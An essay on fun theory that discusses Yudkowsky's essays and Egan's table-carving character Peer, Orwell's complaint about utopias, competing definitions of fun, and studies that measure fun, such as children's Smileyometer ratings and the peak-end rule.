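# Studying fun: how to define it, measure it, and judge its place in a good future

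## What the study of fun asks

Fun theory is the study of what fun consists of, how much of it a given mind could have, and how much it matters in a good life. As a working definition, fun is enjoyable, absorbing activity pursued for its own sake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human rationality, used the name for a web page in 2002 and for a series of essays in 2008 and 2009. LessWrong Wiki's *Fun theory*, an early entry on the forum that hosts those essays, treats fun as the opposite of boredom and covers how to quantify it, how desirable it is and how it relates to human life. The forum's later entry, *Fun Theory*, focuses more on how to design a future society in which people still enjoy themselves.

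The web page and the essays both use the example of Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) who lives as software and spends his days carving table legs. A warehouse beside his workshop holds 162,329 of them, and he can think of nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand. Peer has altered his own mind to feel this way. His exoself, a program that sits outside his personality and adjusts it, gives him a new vocation at random intervals, and each one absorbs him completely while it lasts. The next is overdue. Before the table legs, he read all the higher mathematics in the central library and added several results to group theory. Before that, he wrote more than three hundred comic operas, and earlier still he spent sixty-seven years studying the biochemistry of the brain, until he was satisfied that he understood consciousness.

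Yudkowsky (2008), in *Complex Novelty*, quotes this passage and calls it "utterly horrifying". He doubts that he could bring himself to work for a future that held nothing better. He objects partly to the self-alteration, because someone who can rewire himself to love table legs could as easily rewire himself to love tic-tac-toe, or to lie on a pillow in permanent orgasm. He also objects that Peer learns nothing from carving the 162,329th leg that he had not learned from the earlier ones. Yudkowsky could imagine carving one table leg himself, if he could learn something non-obvious from it.

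Many of his readers did not share the horror. One found Peer's existence "totally acceptable" and possibly delightful, reasoning that if Peer has wired himself to get the greatest satisfaction from carving, then he is getting it, and no alternative would be more meaningful. Another asked for some respect for the pleasure of doing things without having to justify them as educational. A third knew a mathematics professor who had made many archery bows and still enjoyed it.

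### Three kinds of question

Yudkowsky and his readers were partly answering different questions, and the table legs help to pull these apart.

One question is whether Peer is having fun at all. Nothing in Egan's description suggests that he is pretending. The carving absorbs him, he enjoys it, and he does it for no further purpose, so it is fun under the working definition. Yudkowsky's remarks about learning suggest a narrower definition, under which an activity is fun only if the person keeps learning from it. A reader accused him of equivocating, arguing that insight can be fun without being the same thing as fun. A game designer in the same discussion was closer to Yudkowsky's view, saying that most people in his field would describe fun as learning new skills. This dispute is conceptual, since both sides could agree on every fact about Peer's mind and still disagree about whether to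 call his experience fun.

Another question is how much fun there is, and for whom. Yudkowsky takes the passage to mean that once Peer had done some group theory, written his operas and solved consciousness, he had nothing left but table legs. A reader objected that Egan never says this, and that the exoself happened to pick an easy task after several hard ones. The reader seems to be right about the quoted passage, where Egan mentions the random intervals but no shortage of subjects. A mind like Peer's might still run out eventually. That depends on how many different things there are to learn and how fast the mind learns them, so the answer may differ between a chimpanzee, a human and something smarter than either. The question is partly empirical, since psychologists can observe what people tire of and how quickly, and partly mathematical, since it depends on the number of distinct problems.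 Yudkowsky thinks the supply is vast.

Another question is whether a lack of fun would be bad. The reader who accepted Peer's life thought it didn't matter whether Peer learned anything from carving the later table legs. Someone could also grant that Peer has as much fun as anyone has ever had and still think he is wasting his life. Yudkowsky's claim that carving is not "a worthy use of a human-level intelligence" is a judgement about worth, which no report of how Peer feels would refute.

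These questions are easy to confuse. A proof that interesting problems never run out would not show that anyone would enjoy them, or that solving them would be worthwhile. One of Yudkowsky's readers raised this objection, saying he could not see how solving the *n*th random mathematical problem was any better than turning the *n*th table leg on a lathe.

### Terms for judging Peer's life

Something has instrumental value when people want it for what it brings about, as they want money or a dental appointment. It has terminal value when they want it for itself. Fun often has both kinds of value. For example, children learn a good deal from games they play only because they like them. Peer's case removes almost all the instrumental value. He has no use for the table legs, and none of the Elysians, the other inhabitants of his world, will ever hear of his theorems. If his activities have any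 value, it lies in the activities themselves or in their effect on him.

People also disagree about how many terminal values there are. One reader of *Complex Novelty* wanted very few, arguing that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler beliefs when all else is equal, applies to values too, and that something has gone wrong when a generally intelligent agent treats great-tasting beer as an end in itself. Another replied that a preference for simplicity can only override values that a person holds less strongly than that preference. The dispute matters for repetition because, if pleasure is the only terminal value, repetition is bad only when it feels bad, and Peer has arranged for it to feel good. Yudkowsky's position requires at least one other terminal value, and he later argued that avoiding boredom is one.

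Wireheading means producing pleasure by direct stimulation or self-modification, without the activity that normally causes it. The word suggests a wire into the brain's reward centres. *Fun Theory* uses it to illustrate what would happen if people maximised only pleasure, out of everything they care about. They would have endless bliss and no other experiences. Peer is a borderline case because he does carve the table legs, but he engineered his enjoyment of it.

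A reader asked Yudkowsky what separates fun from wireheading if the world is already as good as physics allows and neither has any effect on it. The most useful answer in that exchange was that wireheading is bad because it lacks challenge, novelty, emotion and other people, not because it is internal. Peer's carving lacks at least novelty and other people, so the answer counts against him as well. But some readers saw nothing wrong with wireheading, and the answer does not persuade someone with that view. One of them said that drug addiction is bad because it damages health, and that permanent bliss under the protection of a benevolent superintelligence would do no such damage.

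These disagreements reflect different theories of well-being, which are accounts of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and is free of suffering. By that standard Peer's life is going very well, and a wirehead's might go even better. Desire-satisfaction theories hold that a life goes well when people get what they want. Peer wants two hundred thousand table legs and is making good progress, but the exoself gave him that want, and some desire theorists count only the wants a person would keep after informed reflection. Objective-list theories hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. These lists often include knowledge, achievement and friendship, and by that standard Peer was better off when he was studying the brain.

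Fun theory in Yudkowsky's style does not fit neatly into any one of these theories. *Fun Theory* lists what a fulfilled human life requires, including love, learning, challenge and aesthetic stimulation as well as pleasure, which looks like an objective-list theory. But it justifies the list as a desire theorist would, by arguing that people would want to keep these values on reflection.

### Where the inquiry came from

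Yudkowsky published *Singularity Fun Theory* on his website on 25 January 2002. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology produces minds greater than human ones. The page opens with eleven questions. Five concern quantity: how much fun the universe contains, how the available fun varies with intelligence, whether eternal life will be boring, whether people will ever run out of fun, and whether each steady increase in fun needs an exponential increase in intelligence. Five more concern the kind of mind that can have fun: what emotional make-up it needs, whether self-awareness or self-modification would spoil the fun, whether emotions lose their charm once people can control them, whether a greater-than-human mind would need artificial danger, and whether people would have to remove their own resistance to blind repetition to bear an endless life. The remaining question, the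 only one openly about value, is whether "blissing out" the pleasure centre is the highest form of existence.

None of the eleven addresses what fun is. Yudkowsky does not need a full definition because he needs only one example of fun that everybody would accept. He proposes solving complex, novel problems that break down into smaller problems, with emotional rewards for the steps as well as the final goal. If this activity never runs out, then at least one acceptable form of fun never runs out. He acknowledges that the page contains no full mathematical analysis, and he calls the discussion "rather shaky" because it assumes that future minds keep some part of the human design. He also concedes that, from a high enough vantage point, a drive to solve puzzles is as arbitrary as a taste for fat.

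A notice on the page now directs readers to the essays that replaced it, which Yudkowsky published between 16 December 2008 and 26 January 2009. The last, *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), summarizes the series for novelists and futurists who want to imagine a world where people might want to live.

He gives two main reasons for the project, in an introduction that *Fun Theory* reproduces. If nobody can imagine a future worth living in, people may lose the motivation to work for one. And critics routinely use the prospect of endless boredom as a knockdown argument against longer lifespans and against cryonics, the practice of freezing the newly dead in the hope of reviving them later. (He also thought that a picture of a well-designed world would help to answer religious explanations of why God permits evil.)

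The claim about motivation is a conjecture, which Yudkowsky supports largely with his own reaction to Egan. He says it is small wonder that so few people sign up for cryonics, but he doesn't mention the cost or the widespread doubt that it works. The second reason is stronger, because anyone who says a very long life must be boring is making a claim about all such lives, and a single convincing counterexample would refute it.

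### Orwell's complaint

On 20 December 1943 George Orwell, writing as John Freeman (1943), published an essay in the left-wing weekly *Tribune* on the difficulty of imagining a future worth living in. It is now known as "Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun". Orwell observed that Dickens could make the Cratchit family's Christmas convincing because it was a brief relief from hunger, and that every attempt to describe permanent happiness had failed. H. G. Wells imagined a world without war, poverty or disease. Orwell agreed that everyone wants to be rid of those things, but asked whether anyone wanted to live in the world Wells described. He found "watery melancholy" in William Morris's utopia, considered Swift's noble horses, the Houyhnhnms, dreary, and thought the Christian heaven, as writers usually portray it, would attract nobody.

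Orwell's explanation was that happiness depends on contrast. Overworked and poor people pictured heaven as endless rest on streets of gold, but the picture failed because eternal bliss has nothing to contrast with. He compared the typical author of a utopia to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache.

Orwell wrote only that people cannot describe, "nor perhaps" imagine, happiness except in terms of contrast. If happiness itself depends on contrast, the problem extends beyond literature, because lasting fun would need a lasting supply of hardship.

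Yudkowsky repeats the complaint in *Serious Stories*, crediting Orwell, but explains it differently. In *Eutopia is Scary*, he argues that utopian writers usually want to show how marvellous life would be if everyone adopted their politics, so they make the result comforting and safe, whereas a future that was really better would unsettle us. In *31 Laws of Fun*, he adds that they describe the moment people hear the good news, when they should describe life afterwards. An exhausted peasant would be delighted to hear that nobody has to work again, but perhaps much less delighted two months later.

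In *Visualizing Utopia*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, says that descriptions of utopia sound dull because they lack conflict and challenge. He says they also sound homogeneous, even totalitarian, because it is hard to describe a whole population living in very different ways, and alien because anything far from the present makes many people uncomfortable. The sameness and strangeness may come from the writing more than from the place described, so unappealing utopias are weak evidence that a good future would be unappealing to the people in it. The missing conflict is harder to dismiss, because a world that had solved its problems might really lack it.

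### Whether the inquiry is premature

Orwell thought that the real aim of socialism was human brotherhood and that happiness might always remain a by-product. He did not conclude that somebody should write a better utopia, since he thought that "detailed prophecy is not our business". He pointed out that people in the middle of a world war could aim to end the slaughter without being able to describe a peaceful world in detail.

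A reader of *Complex Novelty* raised a related doubt in 2008. He asked why unpleasant emotional states should trouble people more than poverty, disease or fraud once they can build a general intelligence from scratch and redesign their own minds. He also asked why fun deserves a series of essays if nobody needs one on how to avoid fraud after the singularity.

The doubt about fraud has a fairly direct answer. Critics oppose longer lives because they think people would be bored, not because they think people would be cheated, so the argument about fun is already under way. The power to redesign minds doesn't make the problem go away. Peer has that power and used it to become a man who loves table legs, and fun theory is supposed to help us judge whether he used it well.

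Orwell's caution has more force, at least against blueprints. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky considers a version of it, that the long-run future is too hard to reason about and we should attend to the next few years. He replies with the saying that plans are useless but planning is indispensable, and he worries that people who find the idea of utopia absurd will stop thinking about humanity's long-term direction. Yudkowsky's 2002 project requires less foresight than Orwell feared, because he does not have to predict which kinds of fun people will choose in order to show that one kind need not run out. His later advice to novelists is more open to Orwell's objection, because it deals with daily life in a world that nobody has seen. In giving that advice, he also warns that vividly imagining worlds much better than one's own can drain the life out of the present one.

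## Defining fun and telling it apart from pleasure and happiness

"Fun" has meant light-hearted enjoyment only since the eighteenth century, and has been used as an adjective only since the nineteenth, according to *A Liberating-Engagement Theory of Consumer Fun* (Oh and Pham, 2021). Scholars have written much about play, pleasure and happiness but very little about fun. *Is Fun a Matter of Grammar?* (Field, 2022) quotes Johan Huizinga, who wrote *Homo Ludens* (1938), an early study of play, as saying that the fun of playing "resists all analysis".

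The working definition of fun is enjoyable and absorbing activity pursued for its own sake, but other writers explain it differently. Field explains fun by the grammar of English sentences. Oh and Pham explain it as a mixture of absorption and release, based on interviews and surveys. Yudkowsky treats it in his essays as roughly the opposite of boredom. Huang (2026), in *Fun and the Good Life*, describes the amusement of being outmatched, a kind of fun that the other accounts tend to miss. Nearly everyone would call a good party fun, so harder cases test these definitions better: a good meal, a hard climb that the climber enjoys only afterwards, a game with friends, and Peer with his table legs.

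### Pleasure, happiness and play

Pleasure is the broadest of the terms related to fun. A massage is pleasant, but few people would call it fun. Fun, however, always seems to involve pleasure. When Walter Podilchak surveyed people about their leisure in 1991, they broadly agreed that an activity must be enjoyable to be fun. Most writers therefore treat fun as one kind of pleasure and try to say which kind.

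Happiness can mean satisfaction with life as a whole, which is clearly different from fun, or a passing feeling, which is closer to it. Oh and Pham distinguish even the passing feeling from fun. People are usually happy about something, such as their team winning a match, and the feeling depends on what they hoped for or expected. It can last well after the match, and it can come from something as abstract as news of a promotion. Having fun at the match depends on what the match is like to watch, and the fun stops when the match does. Happiness also often involves meaning, as when someone is about to become a parent, while fun can be quite meaningless.

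Ridge (2019), in *Play and games*, suggests that someone is playing if and only if they are engaged in an unscripted activity for the fun of it. A roller-coaster ride is fun but too passive to be play. This definition assumes we already know what fun is, but Ridge's argument for it bears on the working definition. Many philosophers define play as activity done for its own sake. Ridge thinks they have confused this with doing something for the fun of it, since a person can carry out a moral duty for its own sake and find it onerous. He also doubts that toddlers and simple animals have the concepts needed to do something for its own sake, yet they plainly play. He instead gives a causal account, in which the activity is fun and the fun reinforces it and keeps the player going.

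The objection about duty doesn't apply to the working definition, because the definition also requires enjoyment. But it has to use Ridge's causal reading of "for its own sake", or it would imply that puppies don't have fun.

### Fun as a way of talking

According to Field, most writers assume that fun is a particular feeling, usually without arguing for it, but nobody has managed to describe that feeling. The obvious candidate is flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete absorption in a task whose difficulty matches one's skill. But people get into flow at work without calling it fun, and a television comedy can be fun without putting anyone into flow. The psychologist Gayle Privette held in 1983 that flow is always fun, even at work, and Field accepts that it might take a survey to settle the point. He also considers whether fun is simply pleasure with no moral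 weight, but eating delicious food fits that description, and he thinks people rarely call it fun.

As evidence, he notes that it sounds normal to call playing board games, watching action films, going to a concert, or drinking coffee with friends fun. But it sounds odd to say the same of eating chocolate, having a massage, having a good breakfast, writing books, or just drinking coffee, even though all of these can be enjoyable.

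Field explains the difference with an idea from the linguist Greg Carlson. A generic sentence states a regularity, so observing a single time and place can't settle whether it is true. "The sun sets in the west" is generic, unlike "the sun is setting in the west." Field proposes that "fun" marks a sentence about an activity as generic, while "enjoyable" and "pleasurable" mark it as non-generic. Playing a board game or hearing a song can be fun because people can repeat the same game or song, but drinking coffee is only enjoyable because nobody can drink the same cup twice. Breakfast with friends can be fun because it can happen every Tuesday. On this account, the company matters only because it makes the activity easier to describe as a repeatable event. Even an evening of wine with friends by a lake stops being fun if the speaker describes it in enough detail to make it a one-off.

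The proposal has serious problems. "Eating chocolate is enjoyable" looks just as generic as "playing board games is fun", since no single moment could establish either. Field replies in effect that someone who says "enjoyable" presumably has a particular occasion in mind, but he seems to infer this from the very word he is trying to explain. "Fun" can also describe a single occasion, as in the ordinary sentence "playing Monopoly last night was fun". Field also applies his test for what can recur unevenly. The rules of Monopoly recur while a particular game does not, and the same is true of a coffee recipe and a particular cup. He is aware of this worry and insists on comparing the thing itself in each case, but it is hard to see why the game counts as the thing itself while the coffee recipe counts only as a kind.

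The lists are still useful because they show that fun and enjoyment differ in ordinary speech, even if the grammar doesn't explain why. Field also separates a fun activity from a person having fun. He says a video game is still a fun activity when one of its players is losing and miserable. A claim about how much fun the future holds is presumably about people having fun, so listing many fun activities would not establish it.

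### Fun as absorption plus release

Oh and Pham, who study marketing, started from experiences of fun rather than sentences about it. In their theory, fun combines hedonic engagement, or active immersion in something for pleasure, with a sense of liberation. Liberation here means temporary release from internalized restrictions, such as work and family duties, diets, money worries and the habit of watching one's behavior in company. Either component alone can be pleasant but isn't fun. For example, a beautiful symphony is engaging, and paying off a student loan is liberating.

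Oh and Pham built the theory from 21 interviews in New York and Las Vegas, lasting 45 minutes to two hours each, and 145 written accounts from people in the United States who do small paid tasks online. They asked about a recent occasion when the person "really had fun", though some answers went back decades. An English professor remembered browsing antique shops on a work trip, away from laundry and email. A retired teacher remembered dancing in nightclubs with "total abandon". A woman in her early forties, homeless since she was twelve, said she last had fun at a fair with her grandmother when she was ten. She described pleasant experiences since then, such as talking with local children, but firmly denied that any were fun.

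The accounts also suggested four circumstances that make fun more likely without being part of it. Novelty increases engagement, and an old activity can feel new again after a long gap. Social connectedness also increases engagement, but it means feeling that the experience is shared, not just having other people nearby. Spontaneity increases liberation, whether people drop a plan or improvise within one. Boundedness, a clear limit in space or time, also increases liberation.

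In the second study, Oh and Pham asked 188 people to describe an experience they had found personally interesting, rate how fun it was, and answer questions about each part of the theory. They did not ask for fun experiences because they wanted the ratings to vary. They fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several linked relationships at once. Engagement (with a coefficient of 0.41) and liberation (0.72) predicted fun, and the model accounted for 67% of the variation in fun. Novelty (0.49) and connectedness (0.19) predicted engagement, while spontaneity (0.42) and boundedness (0.36) predicted liberation. Answers to the novelty questions and to the boundedness questions were not very consistent within each set, with a reliability score of 0.63 for both, compared with 0.86 or more for engagement, liberation and connectedness.

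To compare fun with happiness, the third study randomly assigned 296 people in the United States and Britain to recall a time when they really had fun or really felt happy. On seven-point scales, the fun memories scored higher for liberation (6.22 against 5.86) and engagement (6.46 against 6.22), and the happy memories scored higher for meaningfulness (6.35 against 6.10). These gaps are small, with the choice of memory accounting for about 3% of the variation in liberation and 2% in engagement and meaningfulness. Connectedness differed slightly more, at 4%, and novelty, spontaneity and boundedness did not differ significantly. The fun memories were also at least as happy as the happy ones, so Oh and Pham suggested that fun leads to happiness more than the reverse. However, their model assumed that direction, and ratings collected in one sitting cannot confirm it.

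In the same data, engagement predicted fun more strongly (coefficient 0.53) than liberation did (0.41). This reverses the earlier order, so it is unclear which matters more. With both held constant, more meaningful experiences were somewhat less fun (−0.31).

In the fourth study, 286 Americans each described a fun, a happy or an interesting experience, and independent judges rated how far each account involved consumption, meaning buying or using goods and services. The judges rated 69.8% of the fun accounts as largely or definitely involving consumption, against about 30% in each of the other groups. The type of experience explained 17% of the variation in ratings. When other judges rated the accounts from the third study, the difference was smaller, at 46.3% against 28.2%.

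The earlier studies relied on words and memory, so for the fifth Oh and Pham collected 541 photographs that members of a consumer panel had submitted of themselves in either a "fun-filled moment" or a "happy moment". Coders who did not know which was which saw people actively engaged in something pleasurable in 29.4% of the fun pictures and 11.1% of the happy ones. The activity was out of the ordinary in 61.1% of the fun pictures and 34.4% of the happy ones, and needed a specific place in 36.0% and 12.8%. These associations are modest, between 0.23 and 0.27 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), but clearer than most of the questionnaire results. The signs of liberation were weaker. Alcohol appeared in 5.2% of the fun pictures and 1.4% of the happy ones, and the coders could not agree on which pictures were spontaneous.

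The photographs rely less on memory, but they may still reflect stereotypes of fun. Someone asked for a picture of a fun-filled moment may pull a silly face because that is what fun is supposed to look like. Similarly, in the written accounts, people asked about a time when they *really* had fun will think of the trip to Tahoe before the nightly crossword, and trips are novel and bounded almost by definition. Most of the participants were North American, and consumer panels and online workers don't represent even that population well.

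Oh and Pham's tests also fall short of their theory, which says that fun needs both engagement and liberation. In their models, each predicts fun when the other is held fixed, but this would also be true if either could produce fun alone. No one varied how liberated people felt during the same activity, an experiment Oh and Pham recommend. So there is decent evidence that liberation goes along with fun in the lives of American consumers, but much less evidence that it is part of what fun is.

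### Whether release needs something to escape from

Boundedness fits awkwardly among the four because it is a restriction that is supposed to make people feel free. Oh and Pham argue that the boundary keeps out the rest of life. People can enjoy a Saturday night because there is no work on Sunday, and even adults can behave like children inside an amusement park.

For *Critically evaluating the marketisation of fun through a socio-cultural lens* (2024), Nataliia Zaboeva interviewed consumers about what fun meant to them, as well as marketing professionals who sell it. When people described particular experiences, they talked about a liberated self, connection with others and stepping outside normality. When they described the place of fun in their lives, they talked about a constrained self and norms for what kinds of fun suited people like them. Zaboeva concludes that liberation and constraint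 belong together in fun. Conventions limit what people do for fun, but people also use them to recognize and interpret an experience as fun, and sustain them by taking part.

Constraint could contribute to fun in two ways. It might be a frame, like the rules of a game or the gates of a park, and a society free of hardship could provide plenty of frames. Or it might be a burden, so that fun is only ever relief from something. Oh and Pham's history of the word gives some support to the second view, since they link the modern idea of fun to the rigours of factory work and compulsory schooling. If that view is right, fun faces Orwell's problem, in which happiness needs misery to contrast with.

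Their interviews don't support a simple version of it. Students found drinks with friends less fun when they had exams coming up, and the homeless woman, whose burdens were far heavier, said she had no fun at all. A burden seems to help only when a person can set it aside for a while. None of the five studies tested whether someone with no burdens could have as much fun.

### The opposite of boredom

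The phrase "opposite of boredom", from the early wiki entry on *Fun Theory*, is roughly what Yudkowsky means by "fun". But taken literally, it is too broad, since a man running from a bear is neither bored nor having fun.

A better reading starts by defining boredom as the unpleasant state of wanting to be engaged and finding nothing engaging. Fun is then the state of wanting to be engaged and finding something that is. As for what engages people, Yudkowsky's *Complex Novelty* places fun in "the borderland between triviality and impossibility", among problems hard enough to occupy a mind and easy enough to be worth attempting. According to one of his thirty-one laws, *Life should contain novelty*, people get bored when there is too little novelty for how fast they generalize.

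But a mind might not get bored even when it has nothing left to learn from a situation. One reader of *Complex Novelty* asked whether someone who had modified himself never to get bored would still need fun. Another reader answered that he probably wouldn't, but that choosing such a modification would mean valuing the means of fun over the ends.

Yudkowsky thinks minds should be free of some forms of boredom. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, he points out that the visual cortex does not get bored of processing its inputs, and argues that a mind able to inspect and rewrite itself should not be bored by the predictability of its own smallest operations. He wants boredom to respond to repetition at the level where learning could happen. Boredom can then be warranted or unwarranted, which gives "the opposite of boredom" two meanings. Fun might be the opposite of *feeling* bored, in which case deleting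 boredom would do much to secure it, or the opposite of a situation that *deserves* boredom. Yudkowsky needs the second meaning to condemn Peer's life, but it puts a judgement about worth into the definition of fun.

### The fun of being outmatched

Some fun lies outside the borderland. People laugh at their own clumsy slips and enjoy games they have no hope of controlling. In a philosophy dissertation at Duke University, Huang describes this as amusement in being outmatched by the world's challenges. Huang presents it as one kind of fun, not as a definition of all fun, and argues that people easily dismiss its value in standard ethical reflection.

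According to Huang, this is because Western philosophers have mostly asked how far people should open themselves to a world that is generally unfavorable to them, and have paid less attention to how people should take being overpowered by it. A person who is outmatched can experience this as pain or as fun, depending, Huang thinks, on whether she takes herself seriously or lightly. The model for taking oneself lightly is the ancient Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi's butterfly, which feels no resentment when a sudden gust carries it off among a thousand flowers.

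Laura, a student interviewed by Oh and Pham, expected to have fun playing the racing game *Mario Kart* with her boyfriend and his friends. The others goaded her, she couldn't win, and she kept playing for five hours in a fury. Oh and Pham take this to show that pursuing a goal too hard can spoil fun. On Huang's account, the same five hours of losing might have been very funny to someone who cared less about how she looked to others. On both accounts, the difficulty of the game alone does not determine whether the player has fun.

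### The four cases

| | Field | Oh and Pham | Opposite of boredom | Huang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good meal | Enjoyable, not fun | Pleasant, not fun unless it feels like a release | Fun while it holds the diner's interest | Not this kind of fun |
| Climb enjoyed only afterwards | A fun activity, whatever the day was like | Not fun at the time | Fun if being occupied is enough | Fun only for a climber who can laugh at being beaten |
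| Game with friends | Fun | Fun unless winning matters too much | Fun while the game can still surprise the players | Fun for a loser who laughs |
| Peer | Unclear | Absorbed, but with no clear release | Depends on whether boredom has to be felt | Not this kind of fun |

One of Oh and Pham's respondents complicates the example of the meal. This mother, who normally avoided sugar, spent a weekend alone eating ice cream and her children's Easter sweets, and the eating was the best part of the fun. Her enjoyment came from letting herself have ordinary food, which fits the theory of release better than it fits Field's grammar.

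Climbers often call a day like this climb "type 2 fun", meaning that it was miserable at the time but makes a good story now. By the working definition, the climb was not fun because the climber did not enjoy it. Her feeling afterwards is closer to happiness about an outcome. But Oh and Pham's method depends mostly on memory. If they had asked her a month later for a recent occasion when she really had fun, she might well have described the climb, and they would have counted it as an example. Some of their findings about fun may therefore reflect what people like to have done, rather than what they enjoyed at the time.

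Field's theory doesn't settle whether Peer's carving is fun. Carving table legs is a regular habit, which should make it fun, but nobody can carve the same leg twice, which should put it with writing books. The theory of release has a different problem. Peer would probably agree with questionnaire items such as "I felt carefree", and so score high for liberation. But Oh and Pham define liberation as release *from* something, and Egan's passage mentions no duty or worry that Peer has put aside. In human lives, feeling carefree and being released from something nearly always go together, so Oh and Pham didn't need to distinguish them in the questionnaire.

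### What a definition has to do for the future

A definition of fun for questions about the long-term future has to apply to minds very different from those of English-speaking consumers. Field's definition can't do this, and he doesn't intend it to. English could lose the distinction between "fun" and "enjoyable" without anyone's life getting better or worse.

A definition of fun should also leave open the questions people want to answer. If fun means release from burdens, then a world without burdens has no fun by definition, but we still wouldn't know whether its inhabitants would enjoy living there. If fun means learning, then fun trivially ends when learning does. It is better to treat both ideas as claims about what causes fun, because evidence could then count against them.

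These definitions disagree about how much fun there could be in a future that one reader of *Complex Novelty* described. Machines meet every need, people can live as long as they like, and AI could outdo any human achievement. The reader, who takes pleasure in achievement, at first saw no alternative to endless orgasm. If fun requires a burden to escape from, this world has little of it. If fun requires only feeling carefree and having something absorbing to do, there could be plenty. If it is the opposite of deserved boredom, the answer depends on how much is left to learn, and if it is the opposite of felt boredom, people could secure it by altering themselves. People could still have Huang's kind of fun while being worse than the machines at everything, provided they can find that funny.

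The working definition requires enjoyment and absorption, and treats learning, release and company as possible causes. Peer is having fun under this definition, so anyone who objects to his life has to argue about its value. The definition does not easily fit the laugh that follows a slip on the ice, since nobody slips for its own sake.

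## Measuring fun

Researchers usually find out whether people are having fun by asking them. *Taking Fun Seriously* (Stacey, Angstman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 articles on fun in education and at work. Researchers had relied on people's own reports, observers' judgements, or a feature of the activity that they assumed went with fun. Eleven of the articles did not define fun, and few studies repeated earlier ones. Fun scores from different studies may therefore measure different things.

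### Ratings after the event

McManus and Furnham (2010), in *Fun, Fun, Fun*, used focus groups and interviews to write a 40-item questionnaire on attitudes to fun, which 1,100 people completed. Factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, produced five attitudes: that fun involves risk, depends on fun people, causes happiness, takes money, and is spontaneous. Participants also ticked adjectives on a list to describe a situation they had found fun. These descriptions fell into five types, which McManus and Furnham labelled sociability, contentment, achievement, sensual and ecstatic.

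This shows what people think about fun and which kinds they remember, but not how much fun they had. The types also depend on the list, since a list with no words for achievement could not have produced an achievement type.

*FunQ*, a questionnaire for adolescents, produces a score. Its developers tested an initial set of items on 75 students, listened to six 11-year-olds think aloud while answering, and validated the final 18 items with 128 students aged about 12. The items cover autonomy, challenge, delight, immersion, loss of social barriers, and stress. Some of these look more like causes of fun than parts of it. A student who chose her own task could score higher than one who enjoyed a compulsory task just as much, so the total score is a poor way to test whether autonomy makes things more fun.

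Younger children need simpler instruments. *Validating the Fun Toolkit* (Read, 2007) describes three for measuring children's opinions of technology. The Smileyometer is a row of five faces from "awful" to "brilliant", and the child ticks one, ideally both before and after the activity. Children aged eight and nine helped design the faces. Some said a straight mouth made them think of anger, so the middle face has a slight smile. With the Fun Sorter, children rank several activities, often by placing picture cards on a grid. With the Again Again table, they answer yes, maybe or no to whether they would like to do each activity again.

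Read compared the tools with one another. When 24 children aged eight and nine rated computer games, their Smileyometer and Again Again answers had a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. Among 15 slightly younger children, the correlation between the Fun Sorter and the Again Again table was 0.53. So children answer fairly consistently across tools, but they may not be reporting fun. In another study, 13 children aged six to nine ranked four ways of entering text into a computer. Their rankings for "liked the most" matched "easiest to use" (0.80) more closely than "most fun" (0.62), and Read noted that three six-year-olds gave much the same order whatever the question.

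The best-known problem is that children give nearly everything top marks. In early Smileyometer studies, about 60% chose the top scores both before and after the activity. In a later study, more than 40% of children aged seven to nine gave every game the same score, compared with fewer than 10% of those aged 12 and 13. Children may give high scores because they are glad to miss a maths lesson, or because they want to please the adult who is asking, which *Five Degrees of Happiness* calls social desirability bias.

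In *Using the Smileyometer to Measure UX with Children* (UX means user experience), Read and Horton (2025) review 87 papers that used the scale and think the problem of high scores may be overstated. They point out that researchers avoid giving children a bad time, so high scores may often be accurate. In a study of robots, some children did tick "awful".

Read and Horton also ran two new studies. In the first, children aged three and four rated learning activities at nursery, producing 117 usable pairs of scores. The share of pairs with top marks both before and after rose from 14% in the first week to 40% in the fourth. These scores are doubtful evidence, because adults marked many of the sheets while the children pointed, and one researcher saw a child choose "not very good" for an activity the child seemed to be really enjoying.

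The second study is more reassuring. In it, 135 children aged 8 to 11 each rated three of four physical games. A game with a plastic shark that bites players at random averaged 4.30 after play, while the other games averaged between 3.54 and 3.65. Only four children gave top marks throughout. But the order of play may have affected the ratings. The card game Top Trumps averaged 3.95 among children who played it first and 3.33 among those who played it third, and the matching game Dobble fell from 3.71 to 3.21. Ratings for the shark game and bingo did not fall, so general tiredness doesn't obviously explain the drops.

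The scale also has a ceiling. A child who rates the first game "brilliant" cannot give a better game a higher score. Hall and colleagues tried to fix this in *Five Degrees of Happiness* by removing the unhappy faces, but Read and Horton report that ratings from children aged 9 to 11 still clustered near the top. Practice with the scale may help more. One team had children rate ice cream, broccoli and a stubbed toe first, so that they had used the whole range before rating a robot.

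### Enjoyment at the time and in memory

Ratings after the event also depend on memory. Experience sampling mostly avoids this by signalling people at random moments, through a pager or phone, and asking what they are doing and how they feel. Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre, in *Optimal Experience in Work and Leisure* (1989), followed 78 working adults for a week. They counted a moment as flow when the person reported above-average challenge and skill. About half of the moments at work qualified, compared with fewer than a fifth of those at leisure. Yet people were more likely to wish they were doing something else when they were at work. Flow is not the same as fun, but the result suggests that people's preference for leisure is a poor guide to how absorbed they are at a given moment.

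Game researchers use a similar method. The *Game Experience Questionnaire* has a short version for repeated use during a session and a separate module on how players feel after they stop.

Experience sampling has a particular weakness in studying fun, because its signals interrupt the activity. A person deep in a game is probably the most likely to ignore a signal, so the missing answers may come from the best moments. A player who does stop to rate her absorption is less absorbed while she does so.

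Researchers put up with these problems because people systematically misremember how much they enjoyed something. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had 32 men hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the men did the same but kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. When asked which trial they would repeat, 69% chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. Kahneman's explanation, the peak-end rule, is that people judge a past episode mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. A 2022 meta-analysis by Alaybek and colleagues found that duration had almost no effect on later ratings. It also found that the peak and end together predicted those ratings about as well as the episode's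 average did, so memory is not always a bad summary.

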